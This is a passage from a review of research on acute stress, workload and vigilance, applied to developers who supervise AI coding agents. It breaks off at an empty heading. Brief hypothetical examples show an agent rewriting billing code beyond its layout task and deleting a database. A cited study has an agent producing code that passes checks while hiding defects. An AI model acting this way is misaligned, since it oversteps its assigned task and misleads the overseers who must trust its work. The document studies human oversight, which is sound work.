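In 2012, Plessow and colleagues came closer to a supervisor's situation by giving people two tasks that both mattered. The tasks were similar visual judgements, and participants had to prioritise one. According to Dismukes and colleagues, the lower-priority task interfered more with the main one in people under stress. If stress had narrowed their attention to the main task, the other task should have interfered less.

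The similarity of the tasks in Plessow's experiment may have mattered, because it made them easy to mix up. Weltman's divers kept up their central task under stress, but their second task was only to watch for lights. People who supervise AI often have similar tasks. For example, a developer reading the output of two agents working on the same code has to keep two similar streams of text apart. Plessow's experiment suggests that stress could make this harder, even if the developer knows which agent takes priority.

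Stress can also make it harder to keep track of several things at once. In a 2009 study, Morelli and Burton showed people disturbing photographs, then asked them to track several moving objects and ignore others that were also moving. People who had seen the photographs did worse than people who had not. Dismukes and colleagues think this was because the irrelevant objects interfered more, although a general loss of attention would also have lowered performance.

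In a 2002 hearing study, al'Absi and colleagues played different sounds to each ear and found that people stressed by public speaking were better at ignoring sounds in the irrelevant ear. So stress does not consistently make people more or less distractible.

Dismukes and colleagues conclude that stress changes how people weigh different sources of information, and that whether this helps depends on the task. They expect stress to impair real work more consistently than simple laboratory tasks, because real work requires people to keep shifting their attention as priorities change. A pilot under stress might fixate on one task and neglect the rest, but might also become too distractible to concentrate on any of them.

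An interface that hides everything except the failing agent might help a supervisor who is too easily distracted but harm one who has already fixated on that agent.

### Letters, flankers and timing

Some experiments have found no change in attention under stress. Two of them, with 144 people in all, tested directly for spatial narrowing with composite letters, such as a large H made up of small Ls. Identifying the large letter requires a broad view, and identifying the small ones requires a narrow view. If stress narrowed attention, people should get faster at the small letters relative to the large ones. One experiment used ice water to cause stress, and the other used a speech before a reserved committee. Stress made no difference to how fast people identified either size of letter.

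Participants saw the letters 28 minutes after the stress began in one experiment and 23 minutes after in the other, when cortisol was near its peak. By then, bodily signs of the faster response had subsided. The results suggest that cortisol alone does not narrow attention, but they provide little evidence about the first few minutes, when noradrenaline is high. The statistical evidence was also weak, favouring no effect by only about three to one.

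Duehnen and colleagues used a different test, the temporal flanker task. Two letters appear one after the other in the same place, and participants ignore the first and press a key for the second. They respond faster when the letters match. In some blocks of trials the letters usually matched, so the first letter was a useful clue. In others it was less useful or of no use. People normally adjust to this without instruction. In the second of two experiments, a mismatch slowed responses by 109 milliseconds when the first letter was usually a good clue, but by only 51 milliseconds when it was not.

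Before the task, half of the participants went through the Trier Social Stress Test. This raised their blood pressure, cortisol and anxiety, but didn't significantly affect their reaction times in either experiment (45 and 68 people analysed). The stressed participants adjusted to the usefulness of the first letter just as the others did. An additional analysis favoured stress having no effect on this adjustment, by about 29 to one in the first experiment and nine to one in the second.

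In the second experiment, Duehnen and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Stress did not change the brain's early visual response to the first letter, so people apparently saw it just as well. But when the second letter came late, people under stress had prepared less to act on the first, because they showed less of the activity that precedes moving the hand that matched it.

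This may be narrowing that happens after perception, in which people take in the irrelevant item but let it influence their next action less. The evidence is thin, because the difference appeared in only one of several brain measures and not in what people did. Such narrowing could also hurt as well as help. Participants were told to ignore the first letter, but in some blocks it predicted the correct answer three times out of four. A supervisor who makes less use of a clue because it is officially irrelevant may lose a useful warning, such as an unusual pause before an agent makes a mistake.

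### Sudden sounds after a fire

In *Acute stress is associated with increased auditory distraction*, Marsh, Robinson and colleagues (2026) tested narrowing directly against attentional control theory. They compared 36 trainees on an advanced firefighting course in England with 30 students and university staff. The trainees had just spent half an hour on a search-and-rescue exercise in a mock-up of a ship's kitchen, in thick smoke and at temperatures of 60 to 130°C. The comparison group had spent the time in an office or classroom.

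About 15 minutes after the exercise, everyone started a 20-minute computer task. They pressed a key to show whether an arrow pointed left or right while ignoring a sound that came just before it. The sound was the same short tone on 70% of the trials, and a burst of noise or a voice saying "left" or "right" on the rest. People tend to respond more slowly after an unusual sound because it briefly captures their attention.

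If stress narrows attention to the task, the noise bursts should have distracted the trainees less than the comparison group at first, and perhaps more as the stress wore off. Attentional control theory predicts the reverse. In the first quarter of the task, the bursts slowed the trainees by 41 milliseconds and the comparison group by 23. By the last quarter, they slowed the trainees by 12 milliseconds and the comparison group by 11. Accuracy was above 90% throughout and did not differ between the groups. The trainees' greater slowing without lower accuracy matches the theory's prediction that anxiety reduces efficiency before it reduces effectiveness.

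Cortisol does not explain the pattern. It was still rising in the trainees after the task, when the extra distraction had already disappeared, and Marsh and colleagues found no correlation between people's cortisol and how distracted they were. The trainees' own stress ratings fit the pattern better, since they were high just after the exercise and back to their starting level by the end of the task.

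However, the comparison has serious weaknesses. Marsh and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the groups, and firefighting trainees may differ from students and office staff in how they respond to sudden noise. The trainees had also got up about 45 minutes earlier and had just done hard physical work in extreme heat, so tiredness or overheating could have contributed to their distraction.

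The result also does not rule out depletion, which likewise predicts that striking sounds will draw attention. The spoken words, which could contradict the direction of the arrow, did not produce the same clear difference between the groups. A meaningless but conspicuous noise drew attention most easily. Paying attention to sudden noises may even be sensible for someone who has just left a burning room, and it does not necessarily mean that control has failed.

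The extra 18 milliseconds would not matter to a developer supervising coding agents, but where their attention goes next might. They could dismiss a notification in a moment, or follow it into another conversation that takes ten minutes. The experiment measured only the initial shift of attention.

In *Acute stress impairs attentional control and emotional processing in social anxiety*, Li, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested 80 socially anxious people, half of them after a stressful speech in virtual reality. Several brain responses to faces were weaker in the stressed group, whether the faces were angry, happy or neutral. Li and colleagues had expected stronger responses to threatening faces, which should occur if stress makes people more open to threats in particular. They attribute the weaker responses to depleted resources, but the speech caused little stress. The stressed group reported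 more stress only immediately after the speech, and its cortisol did not differ from that of the control group.

### Four tasks and two drugs

These experiments used different stressors, tasks and people, so it is hard to know which difference produced which result. Weckesser and colleagues dealt with this by testing the selectivity, depletion and network accounts in a single trial. Their participants were 303 men, mostly students, with an average age of about 25. Each man completed one session with the Maastricht test and one with its harmless version.

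After either version, the men spent 60 minutes on computer tasks, in twelve blocks of five minutes with short breaks. There were four tasks, all using digits:

- In the rapid stream, 12 digits flashed by at a rate of ten per second, and the men had to identify two of them. This tested visual perception.
- In the stopping task, they classified digits as odd or even but had to hold back their response if a red circle appeared, which it did on a quarter of the trials.
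- In the dual task, they judged whether each of two digits was greater or smaller than five. The digits appeared close together, and the first one had priority.
- In the switching task, a shape told them whether to judge the next digit by its size or by whether it was odd or even.

Each man did two of the tasks in one session and the other two in the next. The trial therefore measured his performance on each task only once, although it measured his mood and saliva both with and without stress. The performance results compare men who had been through the stressful version with other men who had not.

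The study used drugs to test whether hormones were responsible. Some men took atomoxetine, which keeps noradrenaline active for longer, some took hydrocortisone, which is chemically the same as cortisol, some took both, and some took only placebos. If a hormone causes an effect of stress, more of it should make the effect larger or longer-lasting.

Weckesser and colleagues worked out in advance how accuracy should change on each task. They divided the results into an early phase, up to about 40 minutes after the stress test, and a late phase, from about 40 to 80 minutes. Only the network account predicts a reversal between the two:

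| Task | Selectivity predicts | Depletion predicts | Network shift predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid stream | Better | No change | Better, then worse | No change |
| Stopping | Better | Worse | Worse, then better | Worse |
| Dual task | Worse | Worse | Worse, then better | Accuracy unchanged, small changes in speed |
| Switching | Better | Worse | Worse, then better | No change |

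Stress had a clear effect only on the stopping task. The men needed more time to hold back a response, and they succeeded slightly less often. This contradicts selectivity, which predicts that people under stress will pick up a stop signal more easily. It also differs from an earlier meta-analysis, which had reported that stress improved stopping.

It is less clear when the impairment was strongest. Weckesser and colleagues place it mainly in the late phase, when the men succeeded at stopping less often. But the extra time they needed to stop was greatest in the early phase. That time is the more informative measure, because the task kept everyone's success rate near half by giving the signal earlier after each failure and later after each success. Neither measure fits the recovery that the network account predicts for the late phase, although the early slowing fits the first half of that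 account.

In the dual task, Weckesser and colleagues report that stress kept the combined response time for the two digits down but slowed the response to the second. They interpret this as the stressed men staying efficient but giving less priority to the first digit, which had priority in the task. This interpretation is open to question because both groups became faster during the session, and the paper's estimates show the stressed men speeding up less than the others. If their combined time really was shorter while their second response was slower, their first response must have been faster, which would look more like attention narrowing to the main task than a loss of priority.

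Neither drug altered the effects of stress in the way any of the models predicts. This counts against the simple account that noradrenaline narrows attention and cortisol widens it again. The drugs changed the chemistry of the men's saliva, and the men could not tell which ones they had taken. Weckesser and colleagues caution, however, that the dose of atomoxetine may have been too low, and that healthy students may be hard to disrupt.

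The depletion model does best, correctly predicting the results for the rapid stream and for stopping. But it also predicts worse accuracy in the other two tasks, where the men's accuracy didn't change. The selectivity model predicts none of the accuracy results correctly. Weckesser and colleagues conclude that none of the three models can fully explain the pattern.

The effects were also tiny. Stress accounted for at most about 0.1% of the variation in any measure of performance, even where the result was statistically significant. A trial of this size can detect differences far too small to matter at work. In the dual task, differences between the men accounted for about 91% of the variation in accuracy and stress for about 0.01%. For stress of this strength, performance would depend much more on who is supervising than on whether that person has recently been under stress.

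Milder stress than intended may be part of the reason. The trial began during the COVID-19 pandemic, and everyone wore a face mask during the stress test, which may have weakened the social threat. Another limitation is that the stress test lasted about as long as a rise in noradrenaline usually does, so for men who had not taken atomoxetine, even the early phase may have begun after most of the noradrenaline had gone.

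### Whether attention goes to the stressor

The strongest version of the idea is that stress draws attention to its own cause, whatever that is, and away from everything else. These experiments do not support that claim, but they do not quite refute it either, because many of them removed the cause before measuring attention. The firefighting trainees had left the fire, and the men in the Dresden trial had taken their hands out of the ice water, so they could only remember the stressor. A computer task cannot show directly whether they were thinking about it.

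The results conflict in experiments where the stressor was still present. People waiting for a possible shock ignored irrelevant words better in one experiment and worse in another. Esch and colleagues' viewers watched a robbery film after the stressor was over, and they attended to what mattered in it.

The evidence still supports a weaker claim, that stress can change how much weight people give to competing things, often in favour of what already matters to them or what stands out. The stressor itself gains weight if it matters to them or stands out. The theory of arousal-biased competition describes this best, though partly because it rules out so little. It would explain why noise favoured the lights that were more likely to come on in Hockey's experiment and why a sudden burst of noise distracted the trainees. Plessow's experiment is harder to fit, because stress should have helped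 the priority task but harmed it instead.

A failing AI agent usually has both advantages, because it matters to the supervisor's goals and often produces an error message. It is therefore reasonable to expect a supervisor under stress to concentrate on it, although none of these experiments tested anyone supervising AI. There is less reason to expect this when an agent fails without an obvious sign. Its failure matters just as much, but a more noticeable and less important fault elsewhere could attract the supervisor's attention instead.

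The evidence does not favour either outcome for the developer whose manager is watching. Someone absorbed in the work may concentrate on it even more, while someone already worried about the manager's opinion may find it harder to put the worry aside. To find out, researchers would have to stress the same people once with a fault in the system they are supervising and once with something unrelated, and record where they look during the first few minutes.

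## How rising task load and flagging attention become stress

The work itself can put supervisors under stress, either because there is more of it than they can do or because long stretches of watching wear them down. Overload and tedium become stress only when people care about failing and doubt that they can keep up.

### Time needed and time available

East, Farrell and Hendy (2000), in *An Information-Processing Model of Operator Stress and Performance*, set out to build a model of workload that engineers could use when simulating a job. According to Staal, they argue that everything affecting workload comes down to time pressure, which they calculate in two steps:

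- decision time = task load ÷ processing rate
- time pressure = decision time ÷ time available

A supervisor who has 12 outputs to check and can check 4 a minute needs 3 minutes. If the agents will act on the outputs in 2.5 minutes, time pressure (the time needed divided by the time available) is 3 ÷ 2.5 = 1.2. Any value above 1 means there is too little time to finish the work. This supervisor can check 10 outputs before the agents act and has to leave the other 2 unchecked.

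A supervisor can lower time pressure in three ways: by having fewer outputs to check, having more time or checking faster. But people can speed up only to a limit. In *A model of human response to workload stress*, Lemay, Layton and Townsend timed operators on a standard task and then allowed them 80% of that time, then 60%, and so on down to 30%. The operators cut the time they spent on each part of the task by at most 20%. A supervisor who sped up by the same amount would check 5 outputs a minute, finish all 12 in 2.4 minutes and just meet the deadline. With 16 outputs, time pressure would still be 1.28 at this pace, and the supervisor would have to leave about four unchecked.

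The processing rate also depends on what else the person is doing. Staal cites a meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues in which a second task harmed performance on the main one, especially when the two were similar. Checking three agents that are all editing the same code may therefore take more than three times as long as checking one. Practice can reduce this interference. In an experiment by Hirst and colleagues, people who had practised for 50 hours could read prose aloud while taking dictation with little interference.

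Interruptions leave people less time for a task and may add to the work, because people may have to reread what they have forgotten. Speier and colleagues found that interruptions improved decisions on simple tasks but worsened them on complex ones. An alert from a second agent may do little harm to someone approving routine file changes but a lot to someone tracing a bug.

The ratio measures overload, not stress. A developer who can pause the agents has little to fear from a time pressure of 1.2, while another might feel threatened at 0.9 because they don't know how many more outputs are coming. *Combining time and intensity effects assessing operator information processing load* proposes that a similar ratio determines both how loaded people feel and how well they perform, and tests this on data from simulated air traffic control. But feelings don't always match performance. Greenwood-Ericksen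 and Ganey found that people under time pressure rated their own performance lower than others rated theirs, even when it was objectively just as good. Since stress depends on whether people think they can cope, it could set in while they are still coping.

In another part of the meta-analysis, Driskell and colleagues found that cutting the time available for a task seriously reduced accuracy, whereas telling people at the start to work as fast as possible slightly improved it.

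### Dropping tasks and losing track of them

People who have too much to do usually start by dropping what matters least. In a flight simulation by Raby and Wickens, pilots first gave up tasks they could do if they had time, then tasks they should do, and last the tasks they had to do. Sperandio watched air traffic controllers simplify their work in a similar way. When traffic was light, they considered each aircraft's performance, altitude and position. When it was heavy, they worked from altitude alone, which was less precise but good enough.

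Some shortcuts people take under time pressure are not good enough. Rothstein and Markowitz gave people seven seconds to decide which of two sets of numbers had the higher average. People most often chose the set with the larger total, even when it had the lower average. Entin and Serfaty found that people facing hard decisions under time pressure preferred a consultant's easily understood opinion to raw sensor data. Similarly, a developer might read an agent's summary of its changes instead of the changes themselves. This saves a lot of time, but the summary comes from the system the developer is supposed to be checking.

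Overload can also make people anxious, and worry takes up working memory that the task requires, which can make the overload worse. If worry slows the supervisor in the earlier example from 4 checks a minute to 3, the 12 outputs take 4 minutes instead of 3, and time pressure rises from 1.2 to 1.6, giving the supervisor more reason to worry.

Staal concludes that people drop tasks in a sensible order at first but may drop them haphazardly once load and stress become extreme. They may search frantically, jump from one source to another, consider fewer options and go back to methods that have already failed.

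Few studies can separate the orderly response from the anxious one, so it is hard to know when the first gives way to the second. Staal distinguishes the direct effects of load, which occur because there is too much to do, from indirect effects, which occur because having too much to do upsets people. Many researchers treat a heavy load as a stressor by definition, while others describe only the load and leave readers to infer that it was stressful.

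Experiments also tend to combine several pressures. In 1991, Wickens and colleagues had pilots make decisions during a simulated flight while doing a memory task. An annoying tone followed each response and lasted longer if the response was wrong, and the pilots earned more money for doing better on the memory task. Their decisions about the flight got worse, but the cause could have been the extra task, the noise or worry about the money.

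Bodily measures don't necessarily distinguish stress from a heavy workload. Ruffell Smith put 20 three-person airline crews through simulated flights and found that they made more errors in busy periods. Heart rates tended to rise in whichever pilot was at the controls. That pilot had more responsibility, which might cause stress, but also had more to do.

Researchers could separate the effects by keeping the load constant and changing only what is at stake. They could also increase the load in steps and ask people at each step both how distressed they are and how hard they are working.

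### How distress rises with load

Hancock and Warm (1989), in *A Dynamic Model of Stress and Sustained Attention*, argued that the main source of stress in monitoring is the task itself. In their model, people adapt well to a wide middle range of demand. Too much or too little demand strains this adaptation, which then fails in stages. People first become uncomfortable, then perform worse, and in extreme conditions such as severe heat, their bodies fail too. A supervisor should therefore feel the strain before making more mistakes.

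Hancock and Warm thought that each stage might give way suddenly, but Hockey expected performance to decline gradually. If Hockey is right, a supervisor's work should show warning signs before it becomes seriously unreliable. Hockey also distinguished effort without distress, effort with distress, and giving up, which involves neither effort nor distress, so someone who has stopped trying may report feeling fine.

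Szalma and Teo (2012), in *Spatial and temporal task characteristics as stress*, tested the model on 318 students. The students watched one, two, four or eight displays for two-digit numbers whose digits were the same or differed by one, such as 54 or 99. New numbers appeared 8, 12, 16 or 20 times a minute. Each student worked at one speed and did a 12-minute session with each number of displays, then rated workload from 0 to 100 and filled in a questionnaire about stress. The questionnaire's distress scale runs from 0 to 35 and covers tension, unpleasant mood and loss of confidence and control. These are the averages at the slowest and fastest speeds:

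| Displays | Signals detected, 8 a minute | Signals detected, 20 a minute | Workload, 8 a minute | Workload, 20 a minute | Distress, 8 a minute | Distress, 20 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 88% | 23 | 30 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 89% | 76% | 30 | 37 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 87% | 63% | 34 | 44 | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| 8 | 55% | 28% | 53 | 56 | 7.9 | 9.0 |

Distress rose with load, so load can make people feel less able to cope. But the students had scored about 6 for distress before they started, and even the most heavily loaded group stayed in the bottom third of the scale. They were earning course credit, and missing a number had no bad consequences.

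The number of displays made much more difference than the speed, probably because people with eight displays had no time to spare even at the slowest speed. Each set of numbers stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds, which a trial run had shown to be the least time anyone needed to scan all eight. This suggests that adding another agent could strain someone supervising AI more than speeding up the existing ones, at least if all of them need checking at once.

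The evidence that people fail in stages, with discomfort coming before a loss of accuracy, is weaker. At the slowest speed, going from one display to four raised workload and distress but also lowered detection from 95% to 87%, so discomfort did not clearly come first. Accuracy then fell steeply with eight displays, which is consistent with Hancock and Warm's model. Szalma and Teo concluded that parts of the theory need revision.

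At every speed, students also reported less worry with eight displays than with one, which complicates the idea that overload does harm by making people worry. They were tenser and less confident, but perhaps too busy to dwell on it. The questionnaire's worry scale covers self-conscious and distracting thoughts, and it counts daydreams along with concerns about the task, so a rise in task-related worry might not have shown up.

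### Why watching for rare events is hard work

Psychologists long thought monitoring was tedious but undemanding, and attributed the vigilance decrement to underarousal. A later version of this view was that repetitive monitoring makes people mindless, so they withdraw effort without noticing. If so, they should find the work easy and think about it less as time goes on.

Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, asked 64 students to inspect pictures of electronic parts for 50 minutes. Each picture showed a large dot between two small ones, and a part was damaged if one small dot was farther from the large dot than the other was. Twenty parts appeared every minute, and one in 20 was damaged. Half the students pressed a key for each damaged part. The others pressed it for each good part and held back for damaged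 ones. Proponents of the mindlessness theory had designed this second routine to make people respond automatically.

Detection declined over the session in both groups, but neither group seemed mindless. Students rated the workload near the top of the scale. Before the session, their distress and engagement (a measure of energy, motivation and concentration) were close to the average of a large British reference sample. By the end, they were significantly more distressed and less engaged than that sample. They also thought more about the task and whether they were doing it well, with scores on that measure rising from 0.20 standard deviations below the reference average to 0.56 above it.

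That last result is especially relevant to stress, because people who keep wondering whether they are doing well enough may be starting to doubt that they can cope. But the set-up probably added to the strain, because the students sat alone in a soundproof chamber without their watches, had no feedback and knew only that the session would last no more than 90 minutes. Only half of them filled in the stress questionnaire, and the rest rated their workload. Grier and colleagues also compared them with students who felt much better after sorting cards, but that task took only four minutes.

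Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) reviewed the evidence in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* and concluded that monitoring tasks generally make people less engaged and more distressed, and that both effects grow as the task gets harder.

Sustained attention also produces bodily signs of effort. Wixted, O’Riordan and O’Sullivan (2018), in *Inhibiting the Physiological Stress Effects of a Sustained Attention Task*, had 24 students watch a stream of digits for 13 minutes and press a key for every digit except 3. The students breathed faster and had more muscle activity in the shoulder than during 12 minutes of sitting in front of a blank screen. The shoulder measured was on the side not pressing the key, so the key presses don't easily explain the extra activity. These changes are evidence of arousal, though not necessarily of threat.

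However, these tasks all required constant work, unlike a quiet night in a control room. Signals were rare, but Grier's students still made 1,000 judgements in 50 minutes, about pictures that each lasted a fifth of a second. A supervisor who has to approve a stream of small actions by an AI agent is in much the same position, but a supervisor whose agents run for half an hour without producing anything is not.

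There is much less evidence that too little demand causes stress. Szalma and Teo note that direct evidence was lacking for complex tasks, and their own easiest condition doesn't provide it. Students who watched one display at the slowest speed became less distressed, with their average score falling from 6.0 to 4.5. Their engagement also fell, from 13.4 to 9.3 out of 35, the lowest average in the experiment. Twelve minutes of easy watching seems to make people lose engagement rather than become distressed, though a whole night of it might have a different effect.

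A study of real control rooms leaves the question open. Šimůnková, Kozáková and Hon (2026), in *Perceived stress, coping strategies, HRV-based stress index, and attentional performance*, followed 30 men who supervise road tunnels through a 12-hour day shift. Their average stress score, which a finger sensor calculated from variations in their pulse, rose from 45.5 out of 100 in the middle of the shift to 54.9 towards the end. Their scores on a concentration test did not change significantly between the start and end of the shift. But nobody measured their pulse at the start, meals and the time of day could explain the rise in stress scores, and Šimůnková and colleagues did not have access to the device's formula for calculating stress.

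### From a lapse to a backlog

Even if drifting off is not stressful, it can lead to stress later, because the machines keep working. Suppose three agents together produce 3 outputs a minute and the supervisor can check 4 a minute, so the supervisor can easily keep up. Then the supervisor's mind wanders for four minutes, and 12 outputs pile up. If those 12 need checking within 2.5 minutes, time pressure rises to 1.2, the same as in the first example. If the supervisor also has to check everything that arrives during those 2.5 minutes, it rises to nearly 2.

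The backlog takes longer to clear than it took to build up, because only the spare capacity of one output a minute is available for it. The less spare capacity there is, the worse the same lapse becomes:

| New outputs per minute | Backlog after a 4-minute lapse | Time to clear it at 4 checks a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 minutes |
| 3 | 12 | 12 minutes |
| 3.5 | 14 | 28 minutes |

After a short lapse in attention, a supervisor who was keeping up easily can be overloaded by the backlog for some time, even though the agents have not sped up. The supervisor also discovers the whole backlog at once and realizes that it built up through inattention. Both could make it harder to feel in control.

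This happens only when agents keep going without approval. Many coding agents stop and wait when they have a question, so three of them can never have more than three questions waiting. A lapse in attention then leaves agents idle, which is annoying but rarely urgent.

The closest experimental evidence concerns sudden changes in load. In *Effects of warned and unwarned demand transitions on vigilance performance and stress*, Helton, Shaw and colleagues (2008) changed how demanding a monitoring task was while people were doing it. The change increased participants' distress, whether or not they had been warned, and made their performance more erratic, though no worse overall. A supervisor might therefore find a sudden peak in load upsetting even with advance notice. But the participants hadn't caused the change, so the experiment can't show how people react to a backlog they created themselves.

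### "AI brain fry"

In March 2026, a survey of 1,488 full-time workers in the United States who use AI at work attracted a lot of attention. Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, conducted it with researchers including some from the University of California, Riverside. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues reported the results in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*.

A survey reported in Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* asked people whether they had ever experienced mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity". Of those who used AI, 14% said yes. They described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, headaches and slower decisions. People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk.

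*‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that people in the survey whose work with AI required a lot of oversight, such as reading and interpreting a language model's text, put in 14% more mental effort than others. They also reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. People who used up to three AI tools said they had become more productive, but those who used four or more reported much lower productivity. Among those with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of the rest.

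ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* gives the rates of brain fry by occupation. It was most common in marketing, at 26%, followed by human resources at 19% and software development at 18%, so it is evidently not limited to people who run teams of coding agents. Among managers and leaders, the rate was about 9%.

The survey measured self-reported fatigue, not acute stress, and the wording of the question specified the cause. People were asked whether they had *ever* felt this way, so a single bad afternoon counted the same as a daily problem. One finance director gave up after a long session with AI and had to wait until the next day to think clearly, which sounds like exhaustion rather than a response that passes within an hour. The survey also cannot establish that oversight caused the fatigue, because people who oversee a lot of AI may have harder jobs.

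Some of the answers resemble overload. Bedard told Rogelberg that people felt there were "too many decisions to make" and that things were moving too fast for them. High time pressure would feel like this, and some of these people were plausibly under acute stress at the time. Rogelberg also describes an eight-month study of a 200-person technology company, led by University of California, Berkeley researchers, in which AI tools increased employees' workload and led to more burnout. Burnout is a form of chronic stress, so that study too has little to do with the first few minutes of a crisis.

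To test whether adding agents causes acute stress, researchers would have to randomly assign people to supervise different numbers of them, such as two, four or eight. They would also need to record heart rate and ask people during the work whether they felt able to cope, because a rating of effort alone would not distinguish a busy supervisor from a threatened one. Szalma and Teo's results suggest that distress would rise with the number of agents, but people who supervise AI agents can often pause a display or request a summary, which the students in that study could not do.

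## Why an unexpected output from a machine or an AI raises stress

Overload builds up over minutes, but a single unexpected output can upset a supervisor who had little to do a moment earlier. An unexpected output is a machine action or answer that the supervisor did not predict and cannot immediately explain. For example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix the layout of a report page, then finds that it has also rewritten part of the code that bills customers. Whether this is stressful depends on what the developer can find out about the change, how much the billing code matters and how soon it will run.

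### Startle, surprise and automation surprise

Startle and surprise have different causes, though pilots often use the words interchangeably. Startle is a fast reflex to a sudden, intense stimulus, such as a pistol shot. People blink and tense the muscles of the face and neck, with the first measurable signs after 10 to 20 milliseconds, according to Landman's (2019) thesis on how pilots respond to unexpected events. Surprise is a slower response to something that conflicts with a person's expectations and is hard to explain. It interrupts what the person is doing and makes them look for a cause.

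Startle and surprise can each occur without the other. Lightning can startle a pilot who knows there is a thunderstorm ahead, and a fault that develops quietly can surprise a pilot without startling them. Surprise doesn't require a stimulus. Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023), in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*, point out that people can be surprised when something they expected fails to happen. For example, a supervisor might be surprised that an agent has produced nothing for an hour.

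The effects of startle wear off quickly. In the experiments that Diarra and colleagues reviewed, people recovered simple movements within one to three seconds of a startling noise, but for 30 to 60 seconds they did worse at tasks that required thought. Surprise can last much longer, because people may take a long time to find an explanation for what happened.

Surprise also seems to be more common than startle. Between 1994 and 2013, a US database of aviation incidents received 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle. These counts are rough because pilots use the words loosely. The gap is probably wider at a desk, where few outputs come with a sudden loud noise. Landman's project began with a title about inducing startle in flight crews, at a time when the loss of Air France 447 had drawn attention to startle, but it came to focus on surprise.

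In 1997, Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings described automation surprise, a kind of surprise specific to supervisory work. A crew discovers that the autopilot has done something they did not expect, or has not done something they did expect. The surprise begins with a misunderstanding that leaves the crew with a wrong idea of what the system is doing. They may not find out until the aircraft behaves oddly, and then they ask why it did that, what it will do next and how it got into this mode. The developer's agent may likewise have misread the request in its first minute and worked on the wrong thing for an hour.

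### Rebuilding an explanation while events continue

*Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) combines research on startle, surprise and stress into one model. The model centres on the frame, a mental structure such as a story, map or plan that links pieces of information and gives them meaning. The developer's frame might be that the agent is changing the layout of one page. That frame helps the developer decide where to look, what each change means and what to do next.

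People continually test their frame against what they see. They may miss a small mismatch, especially if the frame makes it seem unlikely. A larger one surprises them, and they can resolve it in three ways:

- They can keep the frame and reject the new information. The developer decides that the billing changes must be another agent's work.
- They can add to the frame. The developer works out that the report page and the billing code share a function, so the agent had to change both.
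- They can replace the frame. The developer concludes that the agent misunderstood the request, and that everything it did needs checking.

Replacing a frame takes the most effort, and people tend to avoid it. *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise* describes attention narrowing at this point, as pilots try to confirm the wrong frame instead of looking for more information. This resembles cue narrowing, but it could also happen to someone who is calm.

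Meanwhile the aircraft keeps flying, or the other agents keep running. Someone who has lost one frame and not yet found another has little to guide them and tends to react to one thing after another. Landman and colleagues argue that surprise can cause stress because it suddenly gives people more to do and makes them aware that they don't understand the situation well enough. Stress then makes it harder to see how pieces of information fit together, which slows the search for a new frame, so surprise and stress can prolong each other.

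Surprise also makes time pressure hard to judge. Until the developer knows why the agent changed the billing code, the repair might take a minute or an afternoon, and that uncertainty makes it hard to feel confident about coping.

The model draws on earlier theories, and researchers have tested only parts of it. In two experiments, Landman misled non-pilots about which way an aircraft was tilting, then had them level it using the artificial horizon, the instrument that shows the tilt. Their false expectation made some misread the instrument and steer the wrong way, and a few took a very long time to correct the mistake. Landman concludes that confusion in an emergency comes from the mismatch between frame and situation, not necessarily from overwhelming stress. A supervisor may therefore be confused after an odd output without being stressed.

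### From an odd output to a sense of threat

The argument that an unexpected output causes acute stress has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The supervisor notices the output.
2. The supervisor cannot explain it.
3. It matters, and the supervisor is responsible for what happens.
4. The supervisor has too little time, or lacks the means, to correct it.
5. The supervisor therefore sees a threat and doubts being able to manage it.

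People often fail to notice errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that passed the automatic checks but had a hidden defect, and sometimes code that visibly failed the checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. Some made only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

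People can miss an AI's errors even when lives are at stake. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses rated how worried they were about patients in ten past intensive-care cases. When an AI tool's predictions were most misleading, the participants were 96–120% worse at telling emergencies from other cases than they were without the tool. A drop of more than 100% implies that they worried more about the patients who were not in danger. They didn't reliably recognise wrong predictions, so a wrong prediction could have reassured them as easily as alarmed them.

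Knowing what caused an error usually reduces the supervisor's stress because it suggests a remedy. If an agent's tests fail because a software library is missing, a developer who has seen this before installs the library and moves on. But a developer who knows that the agent has deleted the only copy of a database still has good reason to be alarmed.

Some unexpected outputs don't matter enough to be stressful. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who took less care over low-stakes work. One recalled an AI citing an article that did not exist. The user said the discovery "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to check things. This surprise seems to have improved the user's oversight, and nothing in the account suggests distress. Responsibility also affects stress. A passing colleague who spotted the billing changes might be as surprised as the developer but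 would have less to fear.

A serious and baffling error need not be a threat if it is easy to undo. If the developer needs 30 minutes to reverse the billing changes and the next bills go out in 20 minutes, time pressure (time needed divided by time available) is 1.5. If the bills go out in 15 hours, it is only about 0.03. Many developers can restore an earlier version of their code in seconds, but they can't unsend an email to 10,000 customers.

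Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have enough control to take it. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. On the appraisal model, this position should be especially stressful because the outcome matters to the supervisor but their effort may not change it.

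Even when all four premises hold, the conclusion is only likely, because a developer who has recovered from worse failures with less time may see the billing problem as a challenge.

### What AI changes

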